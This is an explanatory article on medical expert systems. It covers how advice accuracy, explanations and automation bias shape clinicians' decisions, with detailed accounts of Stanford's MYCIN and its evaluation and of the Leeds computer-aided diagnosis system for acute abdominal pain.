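# Expert systems in medicine and other safety-critical work: how the quality of advice and the user's understanding affect decisions

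## How a system's advice and a user's judgement combine

An expert system is software that gives advice on a particular case, as a human specialist would. A doctor enters symptoms and test results and gets back a likely diagnosis. A pilot hears a warning about another aircraft and how to avoid it, and a caseworker sees a risk score beside a report about a family. When health workers use such software during care, it is usually called clinical decision support.

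Researchers at Stanford University introduced expert systems around 1965. Their programs stored a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applied the rules to the facts of a case until it reached a conclusion, and it could then list the rules it had used. Other developers used probabilities. They counted how often each symptom occurred with each disease in past patients, and the program calculated from those counts which disease the patient most likely had. Machine-learning programs use a large collection of past cases instead of written knowledge, adjusting many internal numbers until their outputs match the known answers. This usually produces no rules that a person can read. The newest form is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. Some writers use the name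 "expert system" only for the rule-based programs. Using it for all these systems suits the study of advice better, because a doctor has to notice a wrong diagnosis whether a rule or a language model produced it.

In most high-stakes work, software recommends and a person decides. The usual reasons, according to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), are that the expert is responsible for the outcome and should be able to override the system when its recommendation is wrong. Responsibility is a matter of law and custom, but whether experts catch the errors can be tested. In experiments, people often accept wrong advice and reject correct advice.

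Advice accuracy is the share of cases the system gets right. An explanation is anything on the screen that gives a reason for the recommendation, and is meant to let the user check it. It can be a chain of rules, written reasons, citations, or a heatmap, which is a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag.

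### Uptake and resistance

Suppose a radiologist reads a scan, writes down a diagnosis, and only then sees the system's answer. Her final answer shows how she treats advice only if the system disagreed with her first diagnosis. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced two measures for such cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures uptake of correct advice. It is the share of cases in which she switches to the system's answer, out of those where she was first wrong and the system right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures resistance to wrong advice. It is the share in which she keeps her own answer, out of those where she was first right and the system wrong. A perfect user would score 1 on each, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will in practice, because some of a system's errors follow no pattern that a user could learn.

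Unless the user's unaided answer is recorded first, a right decision after right advice could mean either that the advice persuaded her or that she already knew the answer. An older measure, over-reliance, counts all the wrong advice that users accept, even when they had already made the same mistake unaided. Both kinds of measure remain in use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 measured over-reliance, 10 uptake and 9 resistance. These differences make the results hard to compare.

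If agreement between user and system leaves the answer unchanged, the two rates fix the accuracy of the final decisions:

Final accuracy = P(both right) + uptake × P(user wrong, system right) + resistance × P(user right, system wrong)

P is the share of all cases that fall in a group. The example uses 100 invented cases, of which the user alone gets 70 right. The table shows the results for a good system and a weak one, each with and without an explanation. The explanation makes the advice more persuasive, raising uptake from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowering resistance from 0.6 to 0.3.

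| | System right in 80 | System right in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 45 |
| Only the system right | 20 | 15 |
| Only the user right | 10 | 25 |
| Neither right | 10 | 15 |
| Final decisions right, no explanation | 78 | 69 |
| Final decisions right, with explanation | 79 | 64.5 |

With the good system and no explanation, the sum is 60 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 78. With an explanation, the user decides correctly in four more of the cases where only the system was right and in three fewer of those where only the user's own judgement was right, which raises the total to 79. With the weak system, the same change in behaviour gains three correct decisions and loses seven and a half, and the user does worse than with no system.

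Even with the good system, the pair gets only 78 or 79 cases right, fewer than the 80 that the system gets right alone. To beat the system, the user must correct wrong advice more often than she rejects right advice, but she corrects it in six cases and rejects right advice in eight. Schemmer and colleagues speak of appropriate reliance only where the pair does better than both the user alone and the system alone. Many systems are deployed with a lower goal, and a hospital may be content with a doctor who does better than before.

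The formula has limits. When there are more than two possible answers, the user and the system can be wrong in different ways, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that they may then settle on an answer neither first proposed. For example, a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with the program's may reconsider and find the right one, which the formula does not account for. The formula also counts all errors equally, although a missed cancer and a needless biopsy are very different harms. Finally, the example holds both rates fixed while the system gets worse, but users may become more wary if they notice frequent errors, though they have little chance of noticing without feedback.

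### When an explanation helps

Call the rise in uptake *g* and the fall in resistance *l*. The explanation changes final accuracy by

*g* × P(user wrong, system right) − *l* × P(user right, system wrong)

so it helps when the ratio of cases that only the system gets right to cases that only the user gets right is larger than *l*/*g*. In the example *l*/*g* is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. The good system has 20 such cases against the user's 10, a ratio of 2, and the weak system has 15 against 25, a ratio of 0.6.

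The difference in size between those two groups of cases equals the difference in accuracy between the system and the user, since the cases that both get right cancel out. So, as a rule of thumb, an explanation that raises uptake as much as it lowers resistance helps if the system is more accurate than the user and harms if it is less accurate. If the explanation lowers resistance more than it raises uptake, the system must be more accurate than the user by some margin for the explanation to help. With the rates above and ten cases that only the user gets right, the system has to be right in more than 75 cases, compared with the user's 70. An explanation that raises both rates helps however accurate the advice is.

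Before such an explanation, the user in the example switched to the system's answer in 60% of the disagreements where the system alone was right and 40% of those where she alone was right. Afterwards, the figures are 80% and 70%. She follows advice more often and is worse at telling good advice from bad, but her accuracy still rises if the system is good enough. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these two effects. It defines reliance as only the probability that the user follows the recommendation, and distinguishes losses due to following too much or too little from those due to failing to tell cases apart. The two switching rates can also make this distinction when read together. If a user switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, her uptake and resistance add up to 1, and her expected accuracy lies between her own and the system's.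 Schoeffer and colleagues proved a related result for yes-or-no decisions in which the advice comes first. If the system beats chance and the user cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, her expected accuracy never exceeds the system's. For example, if the system is right 70% of the time and she accepts 70% of its advice regardless of whether it is right, her expected accuracy is 58%.

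Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, first alone and then with a program's advice. Half of them also saw the words that had most influenced the program. Without this explanation, people accepted right advice 29.6% of the time (uptake) and rejected wrong advice 71.9% of the time (resistance). Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high resistance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same people also rejected right advice 70.4% of the time, so they seem mostly to have stuck with their first answer, whatever the program advised. With the highlighted words, uptake rose to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while resistance barely changed. The group with explanations was slightly better at telling good advice from bad. Its accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points after advice, while accuracy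 in the other group fell by 1.6 points.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found a result much closer to the invented example. Their 274 participants named bird species from photographs with help from a system that was right in 7 of 12 cases, about as often as the participants themselves. Advice without explanation gave an uptake of 41.1% and a resistance of 88.8%. When the system also showed similar pictures with the decisive features highlighted, uptake rose by 9 points to 50.4%, but resistance fell by 16 points to 72.7%. With these rates, adding the explanation would have helped only if the system had been clearly more accurate than its users. Accuracy rose by 7.2 points after plain advice and by 5.5 after advice with the explanation. This difference is in the direction that the break-even condition predicts, but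 it is small compared with the variation between participants, and the formula fits the data only roughly because Casolin and colleagues averaged the rates person by person.

Helping users accept right advice does not always make them worse at rejecting wrong advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with advice that was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only the system's answer agreed with it in 62.5% of the cases where it was right, and found the correct answer in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong. When participants also saw reasons written by an LLM, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the system's 60%. (These measures resemble uptake and resistance but are not the same, because participants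 did not record an answer before seeing the advice.) On visual puzzles, the LLM's reasons brought no such benefit. Participants who saw them found the correct answer in only 16.2% of the cases where the system was wrong, and results did not differ reliably between types of support. This is likely because a reader can check a written argument against the text of a logic question, but finds it harder to check a fluent description of a pattern of shapes against the picture. Each group had only 20 people, so both results need repeating.

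Simple automation bias would appear as high uptake and near-zero resistance. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a dermatology study that uses both rates.

### Stages of testing

Developers usually begin by running the system on past cases with known answers and counting how often it is right. This measures advice accuracy and, for a yes-or-no question, the share of true cases it catches and the share of false alarms. It cannot measure uptake or resistance, because no user takes part. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that good benchmark results in healthcare do not reveal what will happen once a clinician uses the tool. In a variant called silent deployment, the system runs on live cases and records its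 recommendations in a log that staff cannot see. This tests accuracy on current patients, but the recommendations still have no effect on decisions.

In a vignette study, users decide on written or recorded cases. Researchers know the right answers, can ask for a first opinion before they show the advice, and can plant errors, so most measurements of the two rates come from these studies. However, the conditions differ from real work. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants and 7 used a simulated system. The mix of cases is also artificial. Schemmer and colleagues' program was right on 86% of hotel reviews, but they chose the test items so that half its advice was wrong. A clinician who meets one error in fifty cases may well be less alert than a volunteer who meets one in two. Asking for a first answer also changes behaviour, since people may stick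 to what they have already written, and in many real workplaces users see the advice from the start.

In a live pilot, some of the intended staff are given the system to use on real cases for a limited time. The pilot can show whether they use it, how long it takes and where it disrupts their work. Pilots often compare results from before and after the system was introduced, so an improvement may be due to something other than the software, such as a new colleague, a milder winter or the staff's awareness of being watched.

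A randomized trial controls for such rival causes by assigning the advice at random. But in a trial of an expert system, unlike a drug trial, the clinician receives the advice while the researchers measure the patient. The system can affect the patient only through what the clinician does, so a trial may find no benefit either because the advice was useless or because good advice was presented in a form that nobody acted on.

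Clinicians' responses to advice also change with exposure. Some come to accept all of it, some stop reading warnings after too many false ones (alert fatigue), and some learn when the system is reliable. If a trial randomizes advice patient by patient, doctors carry these habits over to the patients for whom they see no advice, and Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the comparison. A cluster-randomized trial, which assigns whole groups such as all patients of one clinician, avoids this problem but cannot by itself separate the system's effect on the first day from its effect after six months. Wang and Baiocchi propose staggering the dates on which clinicians gain and lose the system. Researchers can then compare newcomers with long-standing users, and clinicians who have lost the system with those who never had it, which would reveal any loss of skill. Of the 274 trials in their review,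 51 took repeated exposure into account.

Deployment, the routine use of a system on live cases by the staff it is meant for, is the only stage that shows how well advice works over years, with ordinary staffing and with patients who differ from those in the developers' data. Measurement is also weakest at this stage. There is often no comparison group, and the right answer may never be known for patients whom nobody investigated further. Staff rarely record an opinion before they see the advice, so uptake and resistance usually cannot be calculated. The logs show how often doctors overrode the advice, but not whether they caught an error or rejected good advice.

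## MYCIN: accurate advice, built-in explanations and no routine use

MYCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s, first for bacteria in the blood and later for meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to treat such patients before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to choose drugs on incomplete evidence. In a blinded test it chose them about as well as specialists. It could also display its reasoning at any point in a consultation, but no hospital used it routinely.

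### How MYCIN reached a prescription

Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if–then rules supplied by specialists, 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* divides the program's task into four steps: decide which organisms are causing significant disease, work out what they probably are, list the drugs that might act against them, and choose the best. A single "goal rule" covered all four steps. Its main condition was that the patient had an organism that needed treatment, and its action was to compile the list of drugs and choose the best one.

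The program began each consultation by trying to apply the goal rule to the patient. It had no data yet on any organism, so it looked for rules that could establish whether one needed treatment, then for rules that could establish the conditions of those rules, and so on. This method is called backward chaining, because the program starts from the conclusion it needs and works back to the facts. When no rule could supply a missing fact, the program asked the doctor. For laboratory results, it asked the doctor first and tried its rules only if the doctor did not know. If one condition of a rule failed, the program dropped the rule without asking about its remaining conditions.

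Medical rules have exceptions, so the specialists attached a certainty factor to each conclusion, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (proved). It expressed an expert's degree of belief, not a frequency counted in patient records. Doctors could similarly qualify their own answers. To apply a rule, the program took the certainty of the rule's least certain condition. If that was 0.2 or lower, it ignored the rule. Otherwise, it multiplied that certainty by the rule's own factor. When several rules supported the same conclusion, its certainty increased. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which a doctor had entered *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules raised this in turn to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74.

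### What the program answered to WHY and HOW

Scott and colleagues also print part of a consultation about bacteria from a patient's blood. Question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. The program displays an explanation that the answer will help determine the organism's category, followed by rule 37. It lists the conditions already established, which are that the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the remaining condition is also met, that the infection began outside hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a factor of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

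When the doctor types WHY again, the program moves one step up the chain. It needs the category to identify the organism, and it displays rule 3, which compares the organism with the known members of the category. HOW moves down the chain. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism was facultative, it cites rule 27, which gave that finding a certainty of 0.8. When she asks the same about the dye test, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question she answered.

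Suppose she now replies that the infection began at home. If she was sure of her other answers, the least certain condition is the oxygen finding, at 0.8. The program multiplies this by the rule's own certainty, also 0.8, and records the conclusion about the bacterial family with a certainty of 0.64.

After MYCIN gave its advice, the doctor could type questions in English, such as why the program had ruled out streptococcus. In the printed example, only one rule could have identified the bacteria as streptococcus, and it didn't apply because it required round bacteria and these were rods.

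According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, this facility grew out of a debugging command. Shortliffe had made the program display the code of the rule it was working on so that he could find faults. The team then had the rule translated into English for doctors, and Randall Davis developed the command into WHY and HOW. With these, a doctor could see which findings a conclusion depended on and catch some errors. If she had mistyped the result of the dye test, for example, the answer "You said so" would lead her to the mistake.

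It was much harder to judge whether rule 37 was good medicine. Asking WHY again would take her further up the chain, towards the goal rule, but would never explain why it matters where the infection began. The program also did not show the basis for the specialist's 0.8. Rule 145 excludes five drugs, including erythromycin and vancomycin, with complete certainty for any patient with meningitis. The usual medical reason for such an exclusion is that too little of the drug reaches the fluid around the brain, but the rule contains only the exclusion.

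MYCIN's developers called the missing part "support knowledge". When they later reviewed examples of poor answers, they found that a large group were poor because this knowledge was missing. Clancey, who worked on explanation and teaching in the project, recalled that he wanted "to understand the medicine and logic behind the rules". Other expert systems had the same gap. Swartout, who worked on explanations for a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis, described the traditional methods as displaying prewritten text or turning program code into English.

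A specialist may not need the support knowledge, because she already knows most of the rules and needs only a reminder. But *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, recommended the program for practising doctors with limited experience of particular infections. These doctors stood to gain most from the advice but were the least able to tell a sound rule from a bad one.

### The blinded evaluation

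An earlier evaluation, on blood infections, had given encouraging results that were difficult to interpret because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each patient. Yu and colleagues designed a stricter comparison for meningitis, which the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published in 1979. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and at most three could be viral. The team ran MYCIN, unmodified, on a written summary of each case.

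Five infectious-disease specialists from the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with no time limit and access to any book. The treatment the patients had actually received was the tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. Each judge first wrote down their own recommendation, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

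| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
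| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN led the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant overall difference among the ten prescribers, but the lowest scores could account for much of it. It is safest to conclude that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists, a remarkable result for 1979.

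These cases had no agreed right answer, so the 65% does not measure the accuracy of advice in the usual sense. The judges found even the best-rated specialist's prescriptions unacceptable in more than a third of their ratings. In all ten cases, MYCIN's treatment would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually found. The treatment the patients actually received would also have worked, but their doctors had prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those a single drug or none would have been enough.

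In the three cases where MYCIN's advice did not get approval from a majority of the judges, it had recommended penicillin alone. At least half of the judges wanted to start with two drugs. They disagreed with MYCIN about how far to rely on a probable diagnosis, and a list of the rules it used would not have resolved that disagreement.

No doctor in the study consulted MYCIN before making a decision. A resident who copied all its prescriptions would have raised his rating from 45% to 65%, but nobody knows how often he would have followed its advice or whether he would have noticed a bad recommendation. The judges did not see MYCIN's explanations. Other people had already examined the patients and selected the findings for the summaries. On a ward, the doctor using MYCIN would do both herself, and any mistake she made would enter its chain of rules. Yu and colleagues mention several hundred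 further test cases, some involving current patients, that confirmed the program's competence, but they leave open whether doctors would accept it and how it would affect care.

### What doctors said they wanted

In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, MYCIN's developers recall that they were convinced doctors had rejected purely statistical systems largely because the systems gave no explanations (though one of these, from Leeds, did reach hospitals). They surveyed doctors, but concede that they could not prove explanations made a difference without a controlled study in a clinic.

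Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing in August 1980. The other 61, who were 41% of those approached, were Stanford faculty or affiliated local doctors who did not attend. The physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation system should be able to do, from −2 to +2. They rated the ability to explain its decisions highest (1.42), followed by availability at any time and place (1.14). They did not think it essential that a system never make a wrong diagnosis (−0.45) or never err in planning treatment (−0.25).

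Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians will reject a system that gives dogmatic advice, however accurate it is. This conclusion goes well beyond the ratings, which recorded preferences about a kind of software that few doctors had used. Nobody tested how the respondents acted on right and wrong advice, with and without explanations. The score of 1.42 also does not distinguish between wanting an explanation to check the advice and wanting one to feel more comfortable following it. The sample was local and largely academic. Teach and Shortliffe admit that they cannot generalize from it with certainty, although they expect that a national survey would give similar results.

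The developers' reasons for building explanations leaned towards persuasion. Wallis and Shortliffe list four functions: to help builders find faults in the program, to assure users that its reasoning is logical, to persuade them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and to educate them. The list does not include helping a doctor to reject bad advice. Yet advice is sometimes unexpected because it is wrong, and persuading a doctor to accept it then does harm. Gorry, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose 1973 essay influenced the Stanford team, wanted the program to show each step of a deduction so that a user could correct it, but he was writing about experts who would improve the program, not a ward doctor with a patient waiting.

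### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

By late 1978, before the JAMA article appeared, the team had stopped developing MYCIN. They explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that the program was fully working and that a clinical test would have taken relatively little extra effort. They didn't run the test because they expected doctors to find the program unacceptable for mundane reasons.

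To consult MYCIN before prescribing an antibiotic, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The team considered linking the machines but lacked the resources. MYCIN also ran on a research computer that could not offer reliable service. When the computer was busy, there were long pauses between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour. The developers also doubted that doctors felt any need for help, since most seemed satisfied with the way they chose antibiotics.

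Backward chaining added to the problem, because a doctor who knew the crucial fact could not volunteer it and had to wait until the program reached the relevant question. The team had accepted this because, with short answers to fixed questions, the program did not have to understand descriptions of a patient in a doctor's own words. The same design made WHY easy to answer, since every question came from a rule.

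Some of the reasons MYCIN never entered routine use had little to do with doctors. Two of the project's infectious-disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the researchers preferred to work on new problems in computer science. Doctors therefore never rejected MYCIN. Its developers predicted that they would, which is easy to believe because consultations took up to an hour, but nobody tested the prediction. The later survey also supports it only partly. Physicians rated easy access near the top, but they gave only 0.35 to a system that takes little effort to learn or use and 0.26 to one that needs no typing. Perhaps people who have never sat through a session like MYCIN's underestimate the inconvenience.

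Without maintenance, MYCIN's advice quickly became outdated. Within five years, a new group of antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, had changed the treatment of many common infections. A doctor who typed WHY in 1983 would have seen the same orderly chain of rules as in 1978, with no sign that better drugs had become available.

Shortliffe put the lesson into the title of a 1982 editorial, "Good Advice is Not Enough", and his group had designed its next system, ONCOCIN, with that lesson in mind. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy for cancer patients on experimental treatment plans called protocols. The team began the design in July 1979 by studying how information moved through Stanford's cancer clinic, and doctors there had been using the system on a limited scale since May 1981. It replaced a paper form that they already had to fill in. The screen looked like the form, and doctors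 could enter data in any order and leave most fields blank. They needed half an hour's training, and a session took five to seven minutes on a special keypad with 21 keys. Doctors no longer had to use a command to get an explanation, because a field on the screen showed a brief justification for whichever drug dose they had selected.

Unlike MYCIN's rules, ONCOCIN's came mostly from written protocol documents, with additions from the clinic's experts, and its designers at first avoided inexact reasoning. A doctor could therefore, at least in principle, look up the source of many doses, which was not possible with a certainty factor of 0.8 that a specialist had assigned to a MYCIN rule.

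Once ONCOCIN was in use in the clinic, the team soon found that it had misjudged what doctors would tolerate. Doctors disliked being interrupted with extra questions, so the team moved these to a later part of the form and made them optional. ONCOCIN also required doctors to justify every change to a recommended dose, even if they had only rounded it to suit the size of a pill. The clinic's cancer specialists then set a range for each drug within which no justification was necessary. The addition doctors most welcomed was unrelated to advice. It was a small printer that produced the note on the patient's visit, which they had previously had to dictate.

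This suggests that the developers understood MYCIN's practical problems, but they changed the disease, the users' motives, the hardware and the paperwork at the same time, so nobody can say which change mattered most. They mention formal studies of ONCOCIN's effect on treatment decisions but report no results. Curtis Langlotz and Shortliffe were adapting the program so that the doctor would enter her own treatment plan first and the program would then explain where it disagreed. That order would also have let researchers measure how often doctors accepted or resisted its advice.

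## The Leeds system for acute abdominal pain: from one ward to eight hospitals

While MYCIN stayed in the laboratory, a simpler program was diagnosing emergency patients in Leeds. Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues had it running by 1971. It dealt only with acute abdominal pain, which they defined as pain that had begun within the past week. A doctor who sees such a patient has to decide whether to operate. If the operation comes too late, an inflamed appendix may burst (perforate). But about half the patients on the Leeds ward had "non-specific abdominal pain", for which nobody found a cause that needed surgery, and an operation did not help them.

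### From a form to a probability

The doctor recorded the patient's history and examination findings on a printed form, and at first a research assistant typed them into the computer. *Computer-aided Diagnosis* (Horrocks, McCann and colleagues, 1972) describes a terminal on the ward linked to a large university computer. The system displayed the probability of each of seven diagnoses, including non-specific pain.

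The form took a good deal of research. *Observer Variation in Clinical Diagnosis*, a study of 552 patients with abdominal pain, found that doctors differed widely in how they took a history and examined a patient, but much less once they had agreed on definitions. According to Hasman in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the Leeds group dropped the items that doctors interpreted too differently and defined the rest precisely.

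To get from the form to a diagnosis, the program used Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(disease | findings) = P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × … ÷ the sum of the same products for all diseases on the list

The bar means "given". P(disease) is the share of past patients who had the disease, and each later term is the share of patients with that disease who had the finding. Multiplying these shares assumes that the findings are independent within each disease. For example, it assumes that appendicitis patients with one symptom are as likely to have another as appendicitis patients without it.

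The following example has two diagnoses and invented numbers. The patient's pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, and she has rebound tenderness, which means it hurts when the doctor presses and suddenly lets go.

| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain |
|---|---|---|
| Past patients, out of 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Share whose pain had moved | 60% | 20% |
| Share with rebound tenderness | 70% | 20% |
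| Expected number with both findings | 40 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 16.8 | 60 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.4 |
| Probability | 16.8 / 19.2 = 87.5% | 2.4 / 19.2 = 12.5% |

If she had no rebound tenderness, the program would use the remaining 30% and 80% in the third row, and the probability of appendicitis would be 43%. A mistake in eliciting a single sign can therefore change the leading diagnosis, which is why the definitions mattered.

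The independence assumption is false for many pairs of findings. Suppose the form also asks about guarding, a tensing of the abdominal muscles, and that guarding occurs in exactly the same patients as rebound tenderness. Guarding then adds no information, but the program multiplies by 0.7 and 0.2 a second time and raises the probability of appendicitis to 96%. Appendicitis is still the leading diagnosis, but the doctor sees a 4% chance of being wrong when the real chance is 12.5%.

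The group took its frequencies from the records of real patients. In *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) tested whether clinicians' estimates could be used instead. They ran the program on 472 patients twice, once with frequencies from 600 earlier cases and once with estimates from six clinicians. Hasman notes that the program was significantly less accurate with the clinicians' estimates.

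A probability shows how likely a diagnosis is according to the program, but not why. De Dombal's group thought a doctor needed to understand only that the computer was fallible and that its "diagnosis" was a set of probabilities based on the data entered. She would know to be careful if two diagnoses had similar probabilities, but if the program gave a wrong diagnosis a high probability, nothing in its output would reveal the mistake.

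### One ward in Leeds

The first full test ran from January to December 1971 on one surgical unit and covered 304 emergency patients. The researchers entered the findings of the registrar, a middle-grade doctor, and, in an early silent deployment, withheld the computer's answer from the staff so that it would not influence treatment. The disease the program rated most probable matched the final diagnosis, usually made during surgery, in 279 cases (91.8%). The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6%), registrars in 77.0%, and house surgeons, the most junior doctors, in 72.2%.

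If anything, the comparison favoured the senior doctors, who often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The researchers also counted the program as wrong for eight patients whose diseases were not on its list and two whose doctors could not agree on the findings. The program recognised 84 of 85 cases of appendicitis and wrongly suspected it in six patients with non-specific pain. The senior doctors recognised 75 and wrongly suspected it in 27.

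Cases in which only the program was right outnumbered those in which only the senior doctor was right by 37, so the program's advice could have improved many diagnoses. The study could not show whether doctors would have followed it.

The doctors also improved during the trial. In a series of 552 patients that ended in August 1972, the share of inflamed appendices that perforated before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and unnecessary operations became much rarer. When the trial stopped, both figures moved back towards their old levels. Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues (1975), in *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, saw the same pattern with a simpler version of the system and staff who were new to it. The accuracy of "unaided" clinicians rose from 73% to 84% in the first five months, then fell back once they stopped getting feedback from the computer.

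If the doctors really made those diagnoses before seeing the computer's advice, following correct advice can't explain the rise. Perhaps they examined patients more carefully because the form required it, or because they would soon find out whether the computer agreed. The effect wore off quickly, so they can't have learned much that lasted.

### Eight hospitals

The largest British test of the system involved eight hospitals, from Sunderland to Brighton, with over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared 4,075 patients from a baseline period, before the hospitals had the system, with 12,662 from a test period afterwards. The program now ran on small desktop computers and used data from 6,000 past patients in 13 countries.

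| | Baseline | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Operations that found nothing needing surgery, per year | 313 | 174 |
| Appendices perforated before removal | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Errors that delayed necessary surgery or endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in deaths, which could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.34). The abstract nevertheless reports that mortality "fell by 22.0%".

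Part of the gain in accuracy came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor wrote none fell from 14% to 2%. This could account for up to 12 of the roughly 20 percentage points gained, if every added diagnosis was correct. Firm but wrong diagnoses also fell, from 44.0% to 31.3%, though these figures are not quite consistent with the overall accuracy.

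According to the abstract, doctors used the system in 75.1% of possible cases. The possible cases were the 7,757 patients for whom the project encouraged doctors to get an immediate answer from the computer. Doctors ran the program themselves for 3,451 of them, and a research assistant ran it for another 2,298. (Together these make 74.1%, a point less than the published figure.) So the program produced an immediate answer for only about 45% of the patients in the test period, but the headline accuracy of 65.3% covers all the patients in that period.

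This was a before-and-after comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from new junior doctors, or from doctors knowing that a coordinating centre was checking every diagnosis. Adams and colleagues reply that the two periods had similar patients and that the trends were consistent across hospitals. They rejected random allocation of patients because the system was meant to educate the doctor, but a cluster-randomized trial would have met that objection.

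Another weakness is that a diagnosis counted as right if it matched the one at discharge, which the team made after it might already have seen the computer's answer. A diagnosis of "non-specific pain" often could not be verified in patients who went home without an operation. In the three hospitals where the computer was in the emergency department, admissions fell from 55.8% to 47.4% of patients, so more of the final diagnoses there rested on opinion. The falls in perforated appendices and unnecessary operations are stronger evidence, since surgeons and pathologists could see those results directly.

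### What caused the improvement

To answer this, four of the eight hospitals divided 112 doctors into groups that all used the structured form. Some of the groups also had the computer, some received feedback on their own accuracy, and one had both. Initial accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone, and to 64.8% with the form and the computer. With feedback as well, every hospital averaged at least 68%. In a statistical analysis, the form, the computer and the feedback contributed about equally to the improvement.

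On these figures, the form supplied 11 of the 19 points that doctors gained with form and computer together. Graham Sutton, who had worked with the system in Scotland, accepted in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989) that patients did better after the system arrived, but he attributed much of this to structured data collection and some to audit. He wanted future work to drop the computer, and he accused the trials of poor design and selective reporting. Scarlett, Cooke and colleagues (1986) worked in one of the eight centres and were favourable to the system. In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain at Middlesbrough General Hospital*, they likewise credited fuller data collection, common terms and feedback.

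A structured history sheet could improve diagnosis by reminding a tired house surgeon to ask questions she might otherwise forget, such as whether the pain has moved. In one small comparison, junior doctors made the right diagnosis in 51% of cases without the sheets and 69% with them.

The computer's 8-point effect is better supported than the 11-point effect because it comes from comparing doctors who all knew they were in the project. The 11-point effect comes from a comparison with the earlier baseline, so it includes any improvement that came from being watched. However, Adams and colleagues do not describe assigning the groups at random, and doctors in the same hospital talk to each other, which could have affected the comparison between groups.

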